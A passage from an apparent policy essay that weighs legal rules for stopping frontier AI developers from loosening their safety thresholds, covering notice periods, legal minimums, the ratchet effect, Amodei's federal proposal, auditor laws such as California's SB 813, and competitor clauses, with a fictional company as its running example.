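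The bill expressly protects states' general laws. California's suit against OpenAI relies on them, so it could probably continue. Such a suit can punish a company for deception or harm, but it doesn't give anyone a right to see a threshold or to know when it changes.

European law would also remain, so an American company that had signed the EU Code would still have to send the AI Office its full framework and every update. EU officials could see that the company had raised a threshold, even if California officials no longer had the right to see it.

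## What legal rules could hold thresholds in place without fixing them too low?

A law could forbid a developer from loosening a threshold for a model that has already reached it, while letting the developer correct the same threshold for later models. This would stop the most suspicious edits with fairly little burden on developers, but it would do nothing about a threshold that was weak from the start. To prevent weak thresholds, somebody outside the company has to set a minimum, and that minimum has to rise as safeguards improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal minimum in November 2026.

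| Rule | Route it would close | Where it exists or who proposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change takes effect | Editing the text just before a release | No state law; the EU Code's two-week rule, if it covers revised frameworks | Late changes delay a release |
| The old framework governs a model that has reached its threshold | Editing the text to release a particular model | None of the state laws; the Gateway Learning settlement did something similar for privacy | Some mistaken thresholds apply for longer |
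| A regulator's power to object | Editing and reinterpreting; classification too, if the regulator can test the model | The EU can restrict a model but can't reject a framework; Amodei proposes a power to block models | Expert staff, and delay while they decide |
| A legal minimum | Any route that takes a developer below the minimum | New York's 2025 bill, the FRONTIER Act, Amodei | Fixed costs, which weigh most on smaller companies |
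| Independent review of the justification | Edits with weak reasons | The FRONTIER Act would have assessors judge the largest developers' frameworks | Fees, waiting time and access to secrets |
| Limits on competitor clauses | Lowering safeguards because a rival has | The EU Code, which has no such clause | Sales lost to rivals outside the law |
| Scheduled revision | None directly, but weak thresholds don't last as long | California's yearly reviews, which needn't change anything | Repeated work, and less certainty for developers |

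### When should a change take effect?

Larkfield AI, the fictional company from earlier sections, raised its hacking threshold from three test networks to all five a week before releasing a model that had broken into four. In California, it could wait until 23 days after the release to explain why. If the law required 30 days' notice instead, critics, customers and officials would see the new threshold before anyone could buy the model. ARI complains that SB 53 lets a company swiftly discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. A notice period would at least slow this down. On the earlier assumptions, a month's delay would cost Larkfield about $100 million, but a company could avoid that cost by revising its thresholds well before a release.

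A notice period would also delay good changes. If Larkfield finds in March that its tests miss a common hacking technique, it should be able to fix them that day. The notice period should therefore apply only to changes that loosen the framework, but it isn't always obvious which ones do. When Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold in May 2026, the threshold became easier to reach in one way and harder in another. A law could deal with such cases by requiring the company to apply both versions to every model it has or is training. If any model would need fewer safeguards under the new version, the company would have to wait.

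Notice gives outsiders time to object but no power to stop the change. A stronger rule would hold each model to the framework in force when it reached the threshold. Larkfield could still adopt the five-network threshold for its next model, but it would have to give the current one thirty days of outside testing. The Gateway Learning settlement applied the same idea to privacy policies. The rule would also settle which version of a framework governs a release in California, and no official would have to judge how dangerous the model is.

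Sometimes the old threshold will be wrong. If three networks was too crude a measure, Larkfield would spend thirty days testing a model that didn't need it, which is tolerable. An old promise to halt is a bigger problem because it could delay a model indefinitely. The law would need a way to end such a promise, such as letting a regulator release the company from it.

Companies could also get around the rule by raising the threshold shortly before official testing, since staff who use a model every day often know roughly what it can do by then. Dating the rule from the start of training would make this harder. But any version of the rule gives companies more reason not to admit that a model has reached a threshold, which was already a problem under Anthropic's old policy. The rule works properly only if an outsider can check how the company classifies the model.

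### Why does a fixed limit lose safety gains?

Even if a developer never loosens its limit on risk, the public can lose everything it gained from better safeguards. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose Larkfield may release a model only if the yearly risk of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000. In a given year, there is a 1% chance that someone tries to cause a catastrophe with the model, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt. The risk is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, so Larkfield may release it.

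Larkfield's engineers then cut the failure rate to 1%, and the risk falls to 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A year later, Larkfield builds a more capable model. More attackers want to use it, and the chance of a dangerous attempt rises to 10%. The risk is now 10% × 1% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 again. Larkfield has stayed within its limit throughout, but the public is no safer than before the engineers cut the failure rate.

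The result for the new model depends on what the law holds constant:

| Rule | Highest failure rate allowed for the new model | Risk at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original standard for safeguards | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Keep the original limit on risk | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tighten the limit to 1 in 10,000 once safeguards improve | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |

Under the tightened limit, Larkfield can't release the new model with its current safeguards. It must make them ten times as reliable or restrict access enough to bring the chance of an attempt back to 1%. A promise only to keep the original safeguards gives the worst result, and some real promises take that form. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's unconditional commitment on chemical and biological weapons as a commitment to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections.

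Larkfield could object that if a risk of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable last year, it is acceptable now, and customers get a better model in exchange. That's a good argument if somebody chose 1 in 1,000 by weighing the risk against the benefits, but a poor one if it was simply the lowest risk that last year's safeguards could achieve. A limit on each model also doesn't limit the number of models. Ten models at 1 in 1,000 each have a combined risk of about 1 in 100, if the risks are independent.

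If Larkfield's limit fell whenever its own safeguards improved, its managers would have a reason to stop improving them or to keep improvements quiet. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the textbook example, Soviet factory managers held back production because a good year brought a higher quota. A law can weaken this incentive by tying the limit to the best safeguards that any developer has shown to work, perhaps with a year's delay, so that one company gains little by holding back. The EU's requirement that developers keep their methods state of the art works roughly like this.

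Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so in practice a rule would have to tighten limits on something people can observe. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber requests, it refused far more often than its predecessor. A regulator could have made a similar refusal rate the new minimum for models about as capable as Astra. Developers would then train their models to pass the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing it.

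### Amodei's proposal for a legal minimum

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for federal legislation. Its argument for a law, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

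- Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it.
- Government agencies or approved third parties test and audit models, and the authorities can block a release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
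- The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards don't meet the standard for its level of capability.

The last principle closely resembles Anthropic's policy before February, except that a government would enforce it against all developers. Larkfield could rewrite its framework as often as it liked without reducing its legal obligations. It also couldn't use careless American rivals as an excuse, because they would face the same rule. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

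How much this achieves depends on who has the burden of proof. In Karnofsky's "grey zone", nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. A developer could therefore release the model if the regulator had to prove danger, but not if the developer had to prove safety. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the stricter rule, at least for superintelligence, on the same day as Amodei's essay. Under their proposal, labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

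Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think judging models one by one will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They expect companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This objection is strong against a law that lets developers proceed when a model's dangers are uncertain and weaker if the law makes them wait, though even then a regulator could accept a bad proof of safety.

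The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would constrain companies in practice. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another "for real", and companies could also write risk reports just for compliance unless an outsider decides whether the reports are good enough.

It is also uncertain how hard Anthropic will push for its chief executive's plan. Williams and Freund had already argued that if Anthropic blames a collective action problem for its weaker promises, it should do more to advocate strong rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the essay but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. The only federal bill Anthropic had supported was a draft from October, which Bullock considers much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only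 kicks in if 50 deaths*, the draft would require the Commerce Department to bring its evidence to a federal judge, who could halt a release only over a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Emergency powers like these don't hold thresholds in place. Larkfield's move from three networks to five wouldn't create an imminent catastrophe, and the next ten changes of that size probably wouldn't either.

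### Is a legal minimum regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of Larkfield's $50 billion revenue, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue.

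But the rules would mostly not cover the small custom models. Amodei's principles are for companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A startup that adapts a model for hospital billing would be far below those thresholds.

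Capture is a more serious worry when it produces weak rules. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warned of a federal standard, written by industry, that requires little more than disclosure and stops states from asking for more. It cites Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. A legal minimum for AI could easily end up just as weak, since the companies' engineers know most about what is feasible and may recommend what they already do. Amodei would let states exceed the federal minimum in most areas, which would limit the damage.

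Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a different argument that Sacks had made in September. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits and lost customers already gave them reason to. Anthropic has since delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, so Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, but Anthropic can also end the delay without anyone's permission. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei would keep the existing liability rules and add regulation, which seems better.

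### Who would judge a developer's reasons?

California requires Larkfield to publish a justification but doesn't require anyone to assess it. Illinois's auditors will check compliance but won't assess a developer's reasons. An independent reviewer could ask whether the old test networks really were unrealistic, and why Larkfield noticed only after a model had broken into four of them.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because its licensed assessors would judge whether a framework is adequate. As amuse explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, this would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a lighter version from Anthropic's June framework. An evaluator would publish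 a review of the developer's latest risk report, covering its analytical rigour and whether the evaluator disagreed with the overall level of risk.

#### What happened to SB 813

California nearly created public standards for such reviewers to apply. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, AI developers would have been immune from civil liability for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

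By June 2026 the bill had changed considerably. A seven-member state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and one for going substantially beyond it, and reviewed both at least once a year. The advanced standards would have covered whether a system's risk was appropriate given its uses and the severity of the possible harm. A developer would not have been liable merely for missing a standard, but California would have had a regularly updated benchmark that developers had not written for themselves.

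Lawmakers removed the commission and the standards on 24 August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the cuts but still opposed the bill, partly because it thought California should rely on international standards. OpenAI, however, supported the final version.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and that, from then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must report whether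 the client followed its internal safety standards.

Neither law makes it harder to loosen a threshold. They prepare an auditing profession that a later law might need, and they give developers one reason to use auditors early. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance fears that this will make voluntary audits necessary in practice, which would probably be the law's most useful effect. The group also points out a defect in SB 813, which doesn't establish who decides which standards count.

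California may still bring back the review of adequacy. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to speed up its work and to recommend, by 16 November, whether verification organisations could work inside frontier companies and check their safety frameworks, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

#### Are there enough reviewers?

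The newsletter writer amuse compares mandatory assessors to bridge inspectors. If only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, the shortage has the effect of a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office study the assessor market every year, which would reveal a shortage but not end it.

Independent reviewers are also hard to find because the field is small. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The concern has some basis, since Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks and later rewrote Anthropic's. But METR's work doesn't suggest that it favours the company, since it found Anthropic's AI progress close to a threshold that Anthropic would rather not have crossed. A rule that lets the regulator, rather than the developer, choose the reviewer would help with independence and have few drawbacks.

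### Limits on competitor clauses

Competitor clauses, which let a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, are most dangerous when the developer alone decides whether that condition is met. A law could require the developer to show a regulator its evidence before lowering any safeguard, limit the exception to a fixed period, and forbid the developer to go below the legal minimum. The regulator could then act against the careless rival, which would be safer than letting a second developer become careless too.

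This doesn't work against rivals that the law can't reach. If a Chinese company released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, Larkfield would lose customers and the public would face much of the danger anyway. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by other means, including blocking remote access to data centres and shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment. That may keep American companies far enough ahead to be careful, but a domestic safety rule would then depend on export controls, which a president can relax.

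### How much room should developers keep to revise?

Thresholds can be wrong, and a rule that protected all of them would protect the mistakes too. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, replaced a poor test of misuse with a better one. Williams and Freund don't expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose and warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. A threshold that is too strict also harms safety by taking engineers away from the risks that matter more.

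Regulators have no better foresight than developers. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious what standards models should have to meet and that a trial system of testing was the way to find out, though two years later it wanted mandatory tests. For similar reasons, the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favors guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the agency continually revises with industry. Such guidance adapts well, but it is usually voluntary, so a company can drop it as easily as its own framework.

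Scheduled revision is a reasonable compromise. A developer could tighten its thresholds on any day but loosen them only at fixed dates, say every six months, when the regulator would also reconsider the legal minimum. Changes would then not be tied to a model about to be released. Anthropic's June framework has a similar rule for deciding which developers the law covers. The criteria would be reviewed at least once a year and would eventually be based on capability instead of computing power. ARI argues that a federal law must let an agency make such updates, because Congress can take years to act even when everyone agrees.

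Each review is also a chance to lobby, and it could lower the minimum as well as raise it. A law could require the regulator to show, before lowering the minimum, that the old level had not prevented enough harm to justify its cost. This would be hard to show, partly by design, but the requirement would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for another six months.

If a developer such as Larkfield knows that a threshold will be hard to loosen, it will start with a looser one. Rules on changing thresholds therefore also need a legal minimum, or they will mostly preserve thresholds too loose to constrain developers.
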